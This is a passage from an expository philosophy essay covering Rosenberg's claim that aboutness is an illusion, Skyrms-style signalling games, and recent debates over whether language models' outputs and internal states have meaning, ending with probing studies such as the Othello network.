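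Horgan and Tienson needn't deny that models have this ability, so part of the disagreement is about what to call it. Strawson says as much about his own position, allowing that Luke's states might have everything intentionality needs except experience. If only experience is missing, then saying that a language model's states have no content of their own just means that the model isn't conscious, and it doesn't help us predict which questions the model will get wrong. The view implies something more about machines only if experience does something that unconscious processing can't, such as settling whether "plus" means plus or quus. That claim about experience is also the hardest to combine with physicalism.

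## Rosenberg's claim that aboutness is an illusion, 2009–2022

Paul Churchland denied that people have beliefs, but he thought brains represent the world. Alexander Rosenberg, a philosopher of science at Duke University, goes further and claims that nothing is about anything. He says that when your thoughts seem to be about Paris or the weather, you are under an illusion that evolved because it was useful.

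Rosenberg first argued that aboutness is an illusion in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* (2009), an essay for the National Humanities Center, and then in a 2011 book, *The Atheist's Guide to Reality*. The book's eighth chapter is titled "The Brain Does Everything Without Thinking About Anything At All" (Whereof One Can Speak, *A Guide to Reality, Part 13*). He starts from the premise that the physical facts settle all the other facts. In *Disenchanted Naturalism* (2015), he adds that we can rule out any answer to a philosophical question that conflicts with scientific findings. So if aboutness is real, it must come from some arrangement of physical things, and he thinks no arrangement could produce it.

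### Why one clump of matter can't be about another

A memory of a trip to Paris is a set of connections between brain cells, and Rosenberg's book denies that these connections can be about the city. The philosopher Keith Parsons explains the argument in a critical blog post, *I Seem to be Thinking about Alex Rosenberg*, on Secular Frontier. A red octagon at a junction is about stopping only because drivers interpret it that way, and a yellow triangle would have worked just as well. Something would likewise have to interpret the memory as being about Paris. If another group of brain cells does this, that group must be about the first group, so it needs an interpreter of its own, and so on without end.

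Rosenberg (2015), in *The Genealogy of Content or the Future of an Illusion*, points out that the second group of cells would have to be about two things, the first group and Paris. He concludes that no brain state is about anything, and that road signs and sentences aren't either, since they could only get their aboutness from minds.

This regress starts only if a thing needs an interpreter to be about something. Everyone accepts that stop signs need one. But original intentionality doesn't depend on interpretation, so people who believe in it already agree that interpretation can't produce it. Dretske, Millikan and Shea think a brain state can be about something because of its history or its use, without anything interpreting it, and Rosenberg has to show that they are wrong too.

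Rosenberg thinks that theories like theirs are the only way brain states could have content, and that they narrowly fail because of Fodor's disjunction problem. If you have always reacted the same way to crows and to currawongs, Australian birds that look rather like crows, nothing in your history determines whether your brain state means "crow" or "crow or currawong". Some philosophers conclude that the state's content is a little vague. Rosenberg answers that "crow" and "crow or currawong" are both perfectly definite contents. If no fact determines which one the state has, he thinks we should say that it has none.

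That last step is doubtful. No fact settles exactly where the Alps end, but Mont Blanc is in the Alps and Lisbon isn't. Similarly, the facts might leave open whether your state means "crow" or "crow or currawong" and still rule out "Paris".

Other critics say Rosenberg reasons badly from parts to wholes. In a comment on the National Humanities Center essay, Michael McKenna pointed out that no part of his car can go fast, but the car can. Parsons imagines 10,000 people in a stadium who each hold up a plain coloured card. Together the cards make a portrait of Barack Obama, though no single card is a portrait of anything. These examples show that a brain could have thoughts about things even if none of its cells did, but they don't explain how. The cards are a portrait of Obama because somebody planned them that way and spectators can see the likeness, so their aboutness is derived. Rosenberg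 can also start his regress from a whole brain as easily as from a cell.

### How a rat finds its way

By the time of *How to be an Eliminativist* (2022), Rosenberg was relying mainly on neuroscience. He argues that researchers have found out how the brain does what we credit to beliefs about where things are, and found nothing like a belief.

Grid cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. Unlike the hippocampus's place cells, each grid cell fires at many points, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. If one grid cell fires every 30 centimetres along a corridor, another fires every 50, and both fire at the 20-centimetre mark, they won't fire together again until the 170-centimetre mark. A cell that needs input from both will therefore fire at only one place in a corridor 160 centimetres long. Rosenberg says that neuroscientists have identified a simple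 procedure of this kind, in which signals from grid cells strengthen or cancel one another in the place cells. The actual process must be more complicated, because young rats have place cells before they have regular grid cells.

Other cells respond to the rat's direction and speed. The prefrontal cortex stores the same firing sequences long term, compressed about a hundredfold and sometimes in reverse. When these sequences return to the hippocampus, they combine with activity in the nucleus accumbens, which reflects past rewards and punishments, and the rat takes one path or another. According to Rosenberg, a neuroscientist who knows which cells are firing can tell where the rat is and predict which way it will go, without asking what it believes or wants. The pulses are all alike, and their effect depends on which cells fire, in what order and how strongly. Rosenberg says these processes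 do everything for the rat that beliefs would do, "without being anything like beliefs".

Rosenberg extends this to people because we have the same brain regions as rats, made of the same types of cells in a similar layout, but with far more cells. He also mentions a patient known as HM, who couldn't form many kinds of new factual belief after surgeons destroyed his hippocampus. In a passage that Parsons quotes from the 2011 book, Rosenberg compares knowing that Paris is the capital of France to what a rat learns about where to find a life raft in a tank of water. In both cases, he says, some neurons have become part of a circuit that turns certain inputs into certain outputs.

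HM's case shows that people need the hippocampus to learn facts, but not that the brain stores facts about France the way it stores a route. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital can work out where to find the French parliament, or correct a friend who says the capital is Lyon, and the rat does nothing much like this. Parsons accepts that we recognise our mothers' faces automatically, but he doubts that Rosenberg wrote a book that way, and says that nobody has explained reflective thought in terms of inputs and outputs.

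Rosenberg also compares the brain to Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. People interpret Watson's answers, but Rosenberg says nothing inside Watson is about anything. If it can win without aboutness, he asks, why should its programmers' brains need it? Parsons replies that Rosenberg's book never shows that computers can't think about things. If some can, the comparison gives no reason to doubt that people can too.

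### Whether firing patterns leave anything to represent

Even if Rosenberg is right that the order and strength of firing explain every movement the rat makes, we might still want to know why those movements take it to the food. Imagine an experimenter rotates the landmarks around a maze while the rat is away, and the cell that used to fire at the junction now fires one turning too early. The rat turns left and ends up in an empty arm. Its cells may have fired in the same order and at the same strength as yesterday, when it found the food. To explain why it failed today, we have to mention that the cell no longer fires at the junction.

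Rosenberg could say only that a correlation has broken down. But that explanation would still include the relation between the cells and the maze, as Shea's account does when it says that the cell misrepresents the rat's position. The neuroscientist relies on the same relation when she reads the rat's location from its cells, which she can do only because somebody has already found out which cell fires where.

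Rosenberg also claims the neurons "do not map the space in any sense", because there is no physical isomorphism, or match in structure, between them and the space. He is right that place cells for neighbouring places needn't sit next to each other in the brain. But Shea's correspondence is between the layout of the maze and the links between cells, wherever the cells are. Similarly, a list of the direct trains between stations captures the layout of a railway even if the list is in alphabetical order.

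The replay studies suggest that rats have links like these, but not yet that the rats use them to choose a route. Rosenberg's denial therefore misses Shea's point. It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier paper, which Veit quotes, where Rosenberg suggested that maps might be a model for how the brain stores information without sentences.

Rosenberg's more important reply is that what neuroscientists call representation isn't aboutness, even if Shea has described it correctly. He treats Shea's decision to set aside features such as sentence-like structure as a tacit admission that neuroscience gives no support to beliefs. Shea's theory doesn't show that there are beliefs, and he didn't say it did. But he does say that brain states have content, and he explains what would make that content wrong. Leaving out what is special about beliefs doesn't imply that simpler states are about nothing.

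Rosenberg argued in his 2009 essay that the brain doesn't store information in sentences. Feser, who thinks no physical account of the mind can succeed, replied in a blog post that a state can be directed at an object, as a pointing finger is, without being a statement about it.

Veit sides with Rosenberg. He thinks neuroscientists can keep using the word "representation" for correlations and similarities, as long as nobody takes it to imply that these have meaning. He cites the philosopher Anne Jaap Jacobson, who argues that neuroscientists already use the word in a quite different sense from philosophers.

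The dispute is partly over what it takes for a state to be about something. The rat's cells probably aren't about anything if a state must have exactly one proposition as its content, but they probably are if it only has to be capable of being wrong about something in particular. Rosenberg says that it becomes natural to credit an organism with content once it can make mistakes. A sunflower can't be fooled about where the most light is, he says, but the rat in the altered maze does go wrong. He answers that a real mistake involves falsity, which already requires full-blown content, so nothing lies between ordinary biological adaptation and propositions. But Shea's theory tries to describe something in between, and Rosenberg accepts its description of the brain.

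### Signals without meaning

If sentences get their content from thoughts, and thoughts have none, then sentences have none either. Rosenberg accepts this, and in 2009 he gave a further reason for it. According to Paul Grice, what a speaker means depends on what she wants her hearers to believe, so if there are no beliefs or desires, there is no meaning. Brian Leiter asked in a comment how Rosenberg could rely on a theory about intentions. Rosenberg can answer that he uses it only to show what meaning would have to be if it existed.

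Rosenberg still has to explain why talking is so useful. He answers that natural selection and learning preserve noises that help animals coordinate what they do. He relies on a kind of game that David Lewis described in 1969 and Brian Skyrms later applied to creatures too simple to think.

In a thought experiment, a carcass is equally likely to be by the river or on the hill. One scavenger, the sender, can see where it is and either grunts or hoots. Another, the receiver, can't see the carcass but hears the noise and goes to the river or the hill. If the receiver goes to the right place, both eat.

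To model how they learn, give the sender one jar for each location, each containing a "grunt" ball and a "hoot" ball. Give the receiver one jar for each noise, each containing a "river" ball and a "hill" ball. In every round each animal draws a ball at random from the relevant jar, does what it says and puts it back. If they eat, each also adds another ball of the same kind to that jar. The first four rounds might go like this:

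| Round | Carcass | Sender | Receiver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | River | Grunts | Goes to the river | Both eat and add a ball |
| 2 | Hill | Grunts | Goes to the river | No food, no change |
| 3 | Hill | Hoots | Goes to the hill | Both eat and add a ball |
| 4 | River | Grunts | Goes to the river | Both eat and add a ball |

The sender's river jar now contains three "grunt" balls and one "hoot" ball, and its hill jar contains one "grunt" and two "hoots". The receiver's grunt jar contains three "river" balls and one "hill", and its hoot jar contains one "river" and two "hills". Their chance of eating in the next round has risen from 50 per cent to about 59 per cent. Skyrms and three colleagues proved in 2009 that if such a pair keeps playing, its chance of success will approach 100 per cent. If early luck had favoured the opposite habits, grunts would have ended up paired with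 the hill.

Skyrms measures the information in a signal by how much it changes the probabilities. For a grunt and the river, the amount in bits is

log₂ [P(river | grunt) / P(river)]

Before the first round, a grunt gives 0 bits of information about where the carcass is. After the fourth, a grunt makes it about 69 per cent likely that the carcass is by the river, which gives roughly 0.47 bits. Once the code is perfect, a grunt gives 1 bit.

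Rosenberg concludes that coordination needs no aboutness, and insists that "information" here means only a change in probabilities. Skyrms thinks games like this show how signals can acquire meaning. They agree about what happens in the game, so the question is what more a grunt would need to mean something.

Suppose the code is well established, and the sender mistakes a boulder on the hill for a carcass and hoots. The receiver climbs the hill and finds no food. On Millikan's theory the hoot was false, because hoots have persisted by leading receivers to food on the hill. Rosenberg can say that the hoot failed to do what keeps hoots in use, without calling it false, but on Millikan's theory that failure is what makes it false. The game does not settle whether a grunt means "the carcass is by the river" or "go to the river", but no sensible reading of the established code makes a grunt mean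 that the carcass is on the hill. It is therefore more natural to say that the signals have acquired a simple kind of content than to say that they have none.

The game does answer one argument against Rosenberg by showing that noises can become useful signals even if nobody has beliefs or intentions beforehand. But people who think content is real and came about through selection can accept this result just as readily.

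Feser objects to Rosenberg's use of the word "information". Rosenberg had said that the brain stores information and misinformation, but Feser argues that physical causes carry information only for an observer. A botanist can tell from a tree's 33 rings that the tree is 33 years old. On his view, without the botanist there are only causes and effects, and nothing makes the rings about the tree's age rather than the water in the soil. In the signalling game, though, the receiver's habits pick out the river as what grunts are about, without an outside observer, because the receiver eats only when grunts go with carcasses by the river. Rosenberg can give this answer to Feser, but it uses the same facts that Millikan and Shea use to explain content.

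### Truth, and what an illusion is

Boghossian had argued that anyone who denies content needs a robust notion of truth to state the denial. Rosenberg replies that nobody understands truth well enough to support such an argument. If the sentence "This sentence is false" is true, then it is false, and if it is false, then it is true. Philosophers still haven't agreed on how to resolve such paradoxes. Rosenberg falls back on the deflationary view, and thinks the word "true" survived because it helped people agree on plans while hunting and scavenging. The paradoxes are a reason to be careful about truth in general, but a weaker reason to doubt that an ordinary sentence such as "There is a carcass by the river" can fit the facts or fail to.

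Rosenberg admits that a deflationist needs some reason other than truth to rank neuroscience above folk psychology. He suggests that some real property explains why some theories predict well and keep improving. He calls these theories "eurt" and the others "eslaf" ("true" and "false" backwards), and leaves it to future research to find out what the properties are. If philosophers explain truth itself, he says, he will gladly use that instead. But the obvious reason a theory about neurons predicts well is that neurons are much as the theory describes them, and his view rules out this kind of explanation.

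An illusion is normally a kind of misrepresentation, as when two lines of equal length look unequal. If nothing represents anything, it is hard to see how anyone could be under an illusion. A commenter on the 2009 essay objected that someone with no beliefs can't have the false belief that she has them. Parsons asks how he could seem to be thinking about his cat without thinking about it. If he couldn't tell the two states apart, he sees no reason to allow one and deny the other.

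Rosenberg answers the general objection in a footnote. He says "illusion" should describe only behaviour, specifically behaviour that isn't isomorphic with certain real properties of the surroundings. So saying that people are under the illusion that their thoughts have content is a claim about how they act and talk. He could reply to Parsons that seeming to think about a cat consists of having certain images and inner words, and being disposed to talk about a cat.

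But most behaviour fails to match most properties of its surroundings. A sneeze doesn't match the shape of the room, and it isn't an illusion, so Rosenberg has to say which properties behaviour ought to match. He might say that it ought to match whatever it must match to do its job. That would work for the hoot at the boulder, which sent the receiver to the wrong place. It doesn't work for the illusion of content, because Rosenberg holds that treating one another as having thoughts about things helped our ancestors to cooperate and survive, which means the illusion did its job very well. He says the same of colour words, which he calls useful but badly misleading about the world. In both cases he has to explain how words can be wrong even when they work. He can't give the usual explanation, that the words misrepresent things, because on his view words don't represent anything.

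Feser compares Rosenberg to a mathematician who announces that 2 + 2 = 23, can't explain what this means and promises that later mathematicians will. Rosenberg offers more than that, because he describes the rat's brain in detail and explains how signals could arise. But Feser is right that the arguments for eliminativism are meant to be good now, and Rosenberg doesn't yet have an account of what makes an argument good. Veit also leaves the charge of incoherence open. He suggests that eliminativists might build a theory of knowledge on affordances, the psychologist J. J. Gibson's term for what surroundings allow an animal to do, as a branch allows a bird to perch.

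Veit thinks that after decades of failed attempts to explain content in physical terms, we should presume that content doesn't exist. When he discussed Rosenberg's view with Dennett in 2018, Dennett compared it to Antoine Magnan's 1934 claim that the laws of air resistance make it impossible for bees to fly. Veit replies that science has often overturned what seemed obvious, and that calling content obvious is no argument for it. That is true, but Magnan went wrong by treating a bee's wings like the fixed wings of an aeroplane. Rosenberg may make a similar mistake in assuming that a brain state can't be about anything unless it has exactly one proposition as its content.

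## Whether a language model's words mean anything, 2020–2026

If Rosenberg is right, neither a language model's sentences nor people's are about anything. Most philosophers who write about these models assume that people's sentences do mean something, and ask whether the models' do too.

Engineers make a language model by collecting text, often trillions of words of it, and splitting it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then train a neural network to estimate, for each token, the probability

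P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

or, in words, how likely that token is given all the ones before it. After "To be or not to", the network should give "be" a high probability. If it doesn't, the training procedure adjusts its connections a little. To write, the finished model picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that a chatbot then needs further training. Engineers give it examples of good conversations, and adjust it to favour the kinds of answer that people rank highest. Many current models also take images and use tools such as search engines, but the debate began with models that had only text.

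### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether you could learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would consist of more words you didn't know, so you could look up words forever without finding out that any of them meant "horse". A computer that has only symbols seems to be in the same position. Harnad wanted to know how its symbols could have a meaning of their own, and not one "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He called this the symbol grounding problem. Solving it would mean explaining how a machine's symbols could have original and not just derived intentionality.

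Harnad raised the problem in connection with Searle's Chinese Room, but he was more hopeful than Searle. A dictionary becomes useful once you know enough words to follow some of its definitions, and *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, asks how many words that is. He thought people acquire those first words by learning to pick out horses and other things with their senses, and that neural networks might give a computer the same ability.

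### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system can't learn what language means from text alone. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

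The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said this when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has no idea what she means. Bender and Koller say that A would now discover the deception, if she survived the bear long enough to notice it.

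"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker could use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. What people communicate is usually about something outside language, such as a bear. The octopus in the paper's thought experiment, which intercepts messages between two people, has access only to the expressions.

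The story includes a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning. When Bender and Koller typed a similar plea about a bear into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" But the prediction no longer holds. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, pointed out that models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller had argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies to converse with A, but a model that can generalise doesn't need to. Models have also been trained on far more text than the two islanders' messages, presumably including text about bears.

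The claim about meaning could be right even if the prediction was wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an octopus that imitates so well that the islanders might never notice the switch, and grant that its messages still don't seem to have any meaning of their own. In a second example, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, without showing it what happens when a program runs. They say the model could not learn to predict a program's output. They admit that the code includes tests that specify the expected output for a given input, but reply that somebody would have to equip the model to recognise these tests. This reply is weak, because language models learn to recognise many patterns that nobody has pointed out.

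Bender and Koller also accepted that a system might learn something about meaning from photographs, or from data in which people have labeled how one sentence relates to another. Their argument therefore doesn't directly apply to current chatbots, which have learned from people's rankings of responses and perhaps from images.

The octopus story conflates three questions: whether "Cool idea, great job!" means anything as an English sentence when the octopus sends it, whether the octopus means anything by it, and whether the octopus understands it. The answers can differ. Someone who learns the Welsh national anthem by ear, without understanding a line, still sings words that have a public meaning, and she may mean to honour Wales by singing them.

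### How a model might borrow a name

In the 1970s Saul Kripke explained how people can talk about Aristotle without having met him. People who knew Aristotle called him by a name, others picked it up from them, and it has passed from speaker to speaker ever since. You can join this chain without knowing much about him. Hilary Putnam likewise argued that you can use "elm" to refer to elms even if you can't tell an elm from a beech, because you rely on people who can. Philosophers call these views forms of externalism, the idea that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

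Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, saying that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Luke texts this to a friend. His statement is false, because the proof was Gödel's, but it is still about Peano. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the same sentence, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone. Luke can refer to Peano without any real knowledge of him because he belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man himself.

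Suppose a language model learns from the sentence that Luke read and then produces the same false claim. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's lack of contact with Peano doesn't matter, because Luke has had none either. The words in its training text are more than shapes, because people had already used them to refer to things. Whether the model's words refer depends on whether it belongs to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen leave that open, but they point out that the model looks much more like Luke than like the ants.

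In a 2021 book, *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had also defended an externalist view of AI, but they thought philosophers had tailored the existing theories too closely to human beings. They proposed that a system's word can refer to the main causal source of the information the system associates with the word. This doesn't require the system to have beliefs or intentions.

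Externalism is a good answer to the claim that a model's words can't refer because the model has seen only text, but it doesn't solve Harnad's problem for the learner. The word for "horse" in his Chinese dictionary refers to horses, even if the person studying the dictionary never finds that out. If a model's words refer in this way, they have a public meaning, but the model may mean nothing by them.

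### Whether training can connect a model's states to the world

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and calculates with these vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who consider these internal states as well as the model's words, ask how a vector could be about anything outside the text. They call this the vector grounding problem.

Researchers use "grounding" for several different things, including links from words to other words, to the senses or to a database of facts. Some philosophers think links between words are enough for meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill note that "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning although no such machine exists, and that text contains a lot of evidence about how such ideas are connected. But the same pattern of connections can fit more than one subject, just as the same electronic gate can compute "and" or "or" depending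 on which voltage counts as true.

Links to the senses, which Harnad recommended, don't solve the problem by themselves either. Training a model to match photographs of horses with captions about horses connects one set of vectors with another, but it doesn't explain what makes the photographs' vectors about horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model doesn't need images or a body to have states about the world, and that having them might not be enough.

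Their own answer, like Shea's, requires a state both to carry information about something and to have a function that involves it. A model's states can carry information about Australia because people who knew about Australia wrote some of the model's training text. Training a model to predict the next token seems to give those states only functions that involve text. But engineers can also train a model on people's rankings of its answers, and people often prefer accurate answers. If a state survives this training because it helps the model name Australia's capital correctly, its function involves Australia as well as text.

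But people can reward only what they think is accurate. If most of them believed Australia's capital was Sydney, training would favour "Sydney". The state's function might then be to produce answers that people accept, true or not. A teleosemanticist could answer that people's approval usually depends on the facts, as a beaver's tail slap usually depends on danger. The problem would also be smaller if engineers rewarded a model for writing a program that passes a test, because the result would depend on what the program does, not on what anyone believes about it.

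Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they are not arguing that models understand language or know what they mean.

### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the externalist case. Their argument has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right communicative intentions.
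2. Language models don't have such intentions.

Therefore, the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she said something false, because she meant the animal. If they are right, her intention settles which kind of bat her word refers to, even when her listeners have good reason to understand it differently.

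They make the same argument about pronouns. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", most readers will assume that Maya was wearing the glasses. But if Sita needs glasses to see far, "she" could easily refer to Sita. They argue that if nobody intended either reading, there is no fact about which is correct.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to all words, since any string of letters could mean different things in different possible languages. A "boot" is footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also be part of a car. The speaker's intention connects her words with one set of conventions. Even a child can do this, and the speaker needn't think about conventions. It is enough that her thought about the animal leads her to say "bat".

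Railway station announcements are a problem for the first premise. If a computer joins recorded words to make "The train to Porto is late", nobody intended that sentence, but passengers can still complain that it was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that engineers decided in advance what each recording would report. The makers of a language model made no such decisions about "bat". Still, the example shows that a sentence can have a meaning without anyone intending it at the time, so it may be enough that someone had the relevant intentions earlier.

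For the second premise, they give several reasons why models lack even the simple intentions that a child has:

- Tokens often don't match the meaningful parts of words, so "Jackson" might become "Ja", "ck" and "son".
- The model uses the same vector for "bat" whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- It learns only which tokens tend to follow which, so any intentions it had would be about tokens.

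None of these reasons is strong. Single letters have no meaning either, and people can still read. The point about vectors is true only of the vector the network starts with. Millière and Buckner explain that each layer then changes the vector based on the surrounding text, so "bat" can have one vector in a passage about caves and another in a cricket report. They also warn against assuming that a system can do only what its training scored it on. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people think about many other things.

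Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that even if two vectors differ, we could interpret each in many ways. But Kripke's sceptic would say the same about brain cells. Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves hold that a person's implicit beliefs consist of internal units that correspond to things and vary with them. Researchers would have to look inside a model to find out whether it has units like these.

### Whether a model can defer to other speakers

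Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the externalist claim that a speaker can rely on other people to settle what her words refer to. Suppose Sita overhears the remark about the bat without knowing which kind the speaker meant, and later says, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her word then means whatever the first speaker meant by it. But they argue that relying on others this way itself requires an intention. They quote Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. He got the name from a community that uses it for the emperor, but he doesn't refer to the emperor when he calls the aardvark, because he doesn't intend to.

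Mandelkern and Linzen allowed that reference might require a minimal intention to use words as one's community does. They left open whether models could have this intention, and warned against asking more of a model than of a child. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argues that a model doesn't need the intention, because engineers build it to continue existing patterns of use, which serves the same purpose. Jessica Pepp goes further and argues that people, too, can pass on a name by mechanical repetition.

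Koch's reply seems right for ordinary uses of a name like "Aristotle", but it leaves open which of several people a shared name refers to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise this problem against Cappelen and Dever. Millions of men are called Muhammad, and if the main source of a model's information about the name is a famous boxer, the model would seem to refer to the boxer even when it tells a customer named Muhammad his credit score. An externalist can avoid this result by considering the conversation as well as the training text. If the customer gave his name in his question, the model's use of it comes from him.

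### Why meaningless text would be useful

If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, it might reply that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about whether "bat" here refers to the animal or the sports equipment. In their view, you treat the reply as if a competent English speaker had written it, and pick the reading that fits your question and is likely to teach you something. They call the result ersatz meaning, and say that people would interpret an ant's trail the same way if it happened to spell out a sentence. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for a related tendency to see a mind behind fluent text, much as we see faces in clouds.

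This explains why the reply seems meaningful, but not why it is so often true on the reading you choose. You couldn't learn zoology from ants by reading their trails as English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the model reproduces patterns from text written by people who meant something by it, many of whom knew about bats. This is a good explanation, but it brings them close to the view that the outputs get a meaning from those people.

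### Libraries, photocopies and new sentences

In 2024, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defended the view that language models are like libraries, which are full of meaningful sentences but don't mean anything by them. As Millière and Buckner describe this account, a model's outputs inherit their meaning from the text that people wrote.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because it preserves what Carson wrote. A handwritten copy with enough mistakes would lose her meaning. Lederman and Mahowald think that a model preserves meaning because its training makes it sensitive to whether people can understand a text. To test this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its writing also had the same statistics as English writing, a model would learn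 the same connections and produce the same outputs. They conclude that the model responds to statistics and not to whether people can understand a text.

But a photocopier would also produce the same page in either community, and its copies would still mean what the originals meant, so the test doesn't show that a model's outputs have no inherited meaning. The bigger difficulty is that models write new sentences, and no author has settled what "bat" means in them the way Carson settled what the words in her book meant.

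In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod suggests applying Millikan's theory to language instead of to mental states. Millikan thinks that words, like the beaver's tail slap, persist because they are useful to those who produce them and those who respond. People go on using "bat" for the animal because it gets others to think about that animal. Each new use in this tradition has the same function, while the word for the sports equipment belongs to a different tradition. Grindrod concludes that a model's words can have linguistic intentionality, the aboutness that belongs to a language, even if the model has no thoughts about anything.

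This also suggests how to decide what "bat" means in a model's output. When a model outputs "Bats can fly", it probably produces the word because of what people have written about the animal, so its use continues that tradition. If it outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" with no surrounding text, both traditions may have contributed equally. Hattiangadi and Schoubye may then be right that there is no answer, but that wouldn't make the model's other sentences meaningless.

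### Whether the model means or understands what it writes

A language model seems able to give something a new name, which a library can't do. It might draw a picture out of keyboard characters and invent a name for one part of it. No earlier writer used the name for that part, so the model can't have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald respond with a view like Dennett's, on which the model intends to refer to that part if saying so best explains what it does. We could ask it to redraw the picture with the named part twice as large and see whether it enlarges the right part.

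Cappelen and Dever make a stronger claim. We naturally say that a chatbot has answered a question, and they argue that we should take this literally, as we do with people. Since answering involves beliefs and intentions, they conclude that the chatbot must have those too. Freire and colleagues object that a better conversation may only create a stronger illusion. This is a fair objection to relying on how a conversation strikes us, but it has less force against Lederman and Mahowald, who rely on how well the intention explains what the model does.

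Even if a model's words refer to things, the model may understand very little about those things. Luke can refer to Peano although the only interesting thing he believes about him is false. Similarly, a model's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if the model knew almost nothing about them. To give A useful advice about her catapult, the model would have to know roughly how heavy a coconut is, how far a rope stretches and what would happen if she made the arm longer, none of which it could learn from the history of the word "coconut".

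## Whether language models have internal states about the world, 2022–2026

If a language model gives good advice about a coconut catapult, something inside it must take account of how heavy a coconut is. We can't tell from the advice alone what that something is, because the model may have adapted an answer posted online. Since 2022, researchers have tried to find out by looking inside the models. Their results matter here because most physical theories of content concern what internal states carry information about, what they do and how they got there.

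### Probes and interventions

As a language model reads a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Training fixes the strengths of the connections, but the activations differ from text to text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from them. Suppose you want to know whether a model registers that a text mentions a politician. You label many texts, run them through the model and record the activations, x, at one layer. A linear probe learns a list of weights, w, and a number, b, that make

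w · x + b

positive for texts that mention politicians and negative for the rest. You then try the probe on new texts. The labelled examples need care, because if none of the other texts mention people, the probe may only have learned to detect people.

A successful probe shows that the activations carry the information, which is roughly what Dretske meant by indication. It doesn't show that the model uses that information. Similarly, a detective may learn where a suspect has been from the mud on his boots, but the mud doesn't affect where the suspect goes next.

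In a causal intervention, researchers change a model's activations and see whether its output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give the example of "I ate these", after which a model should rate "apples" as more likely than "apple". If researchers edit the activations so that a probe for plurals classifies them as singular, and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using the information about number that the probe detected. The change has to be the predicted one, since damaging a network almost anywhere will change its output somehow.

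### The Othello network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network with the same design as GPT-2 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. In Othello, you trap a line of your opponent's discs between the disc you place and another of yours. The trapped discs change to your colour, so you can't tell who holds a square just by looking up who played there.

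The network learned to continue the lists with legal moves. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. The network still produced legal moves in those games. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but slightly more complex ones had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent.

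Goldstein and Levinstein explain why the probes' success didn't show that the network itself represented the board. The probes might have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the board using rules learned during their own training. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations to turn a black disc white. The network then produced moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

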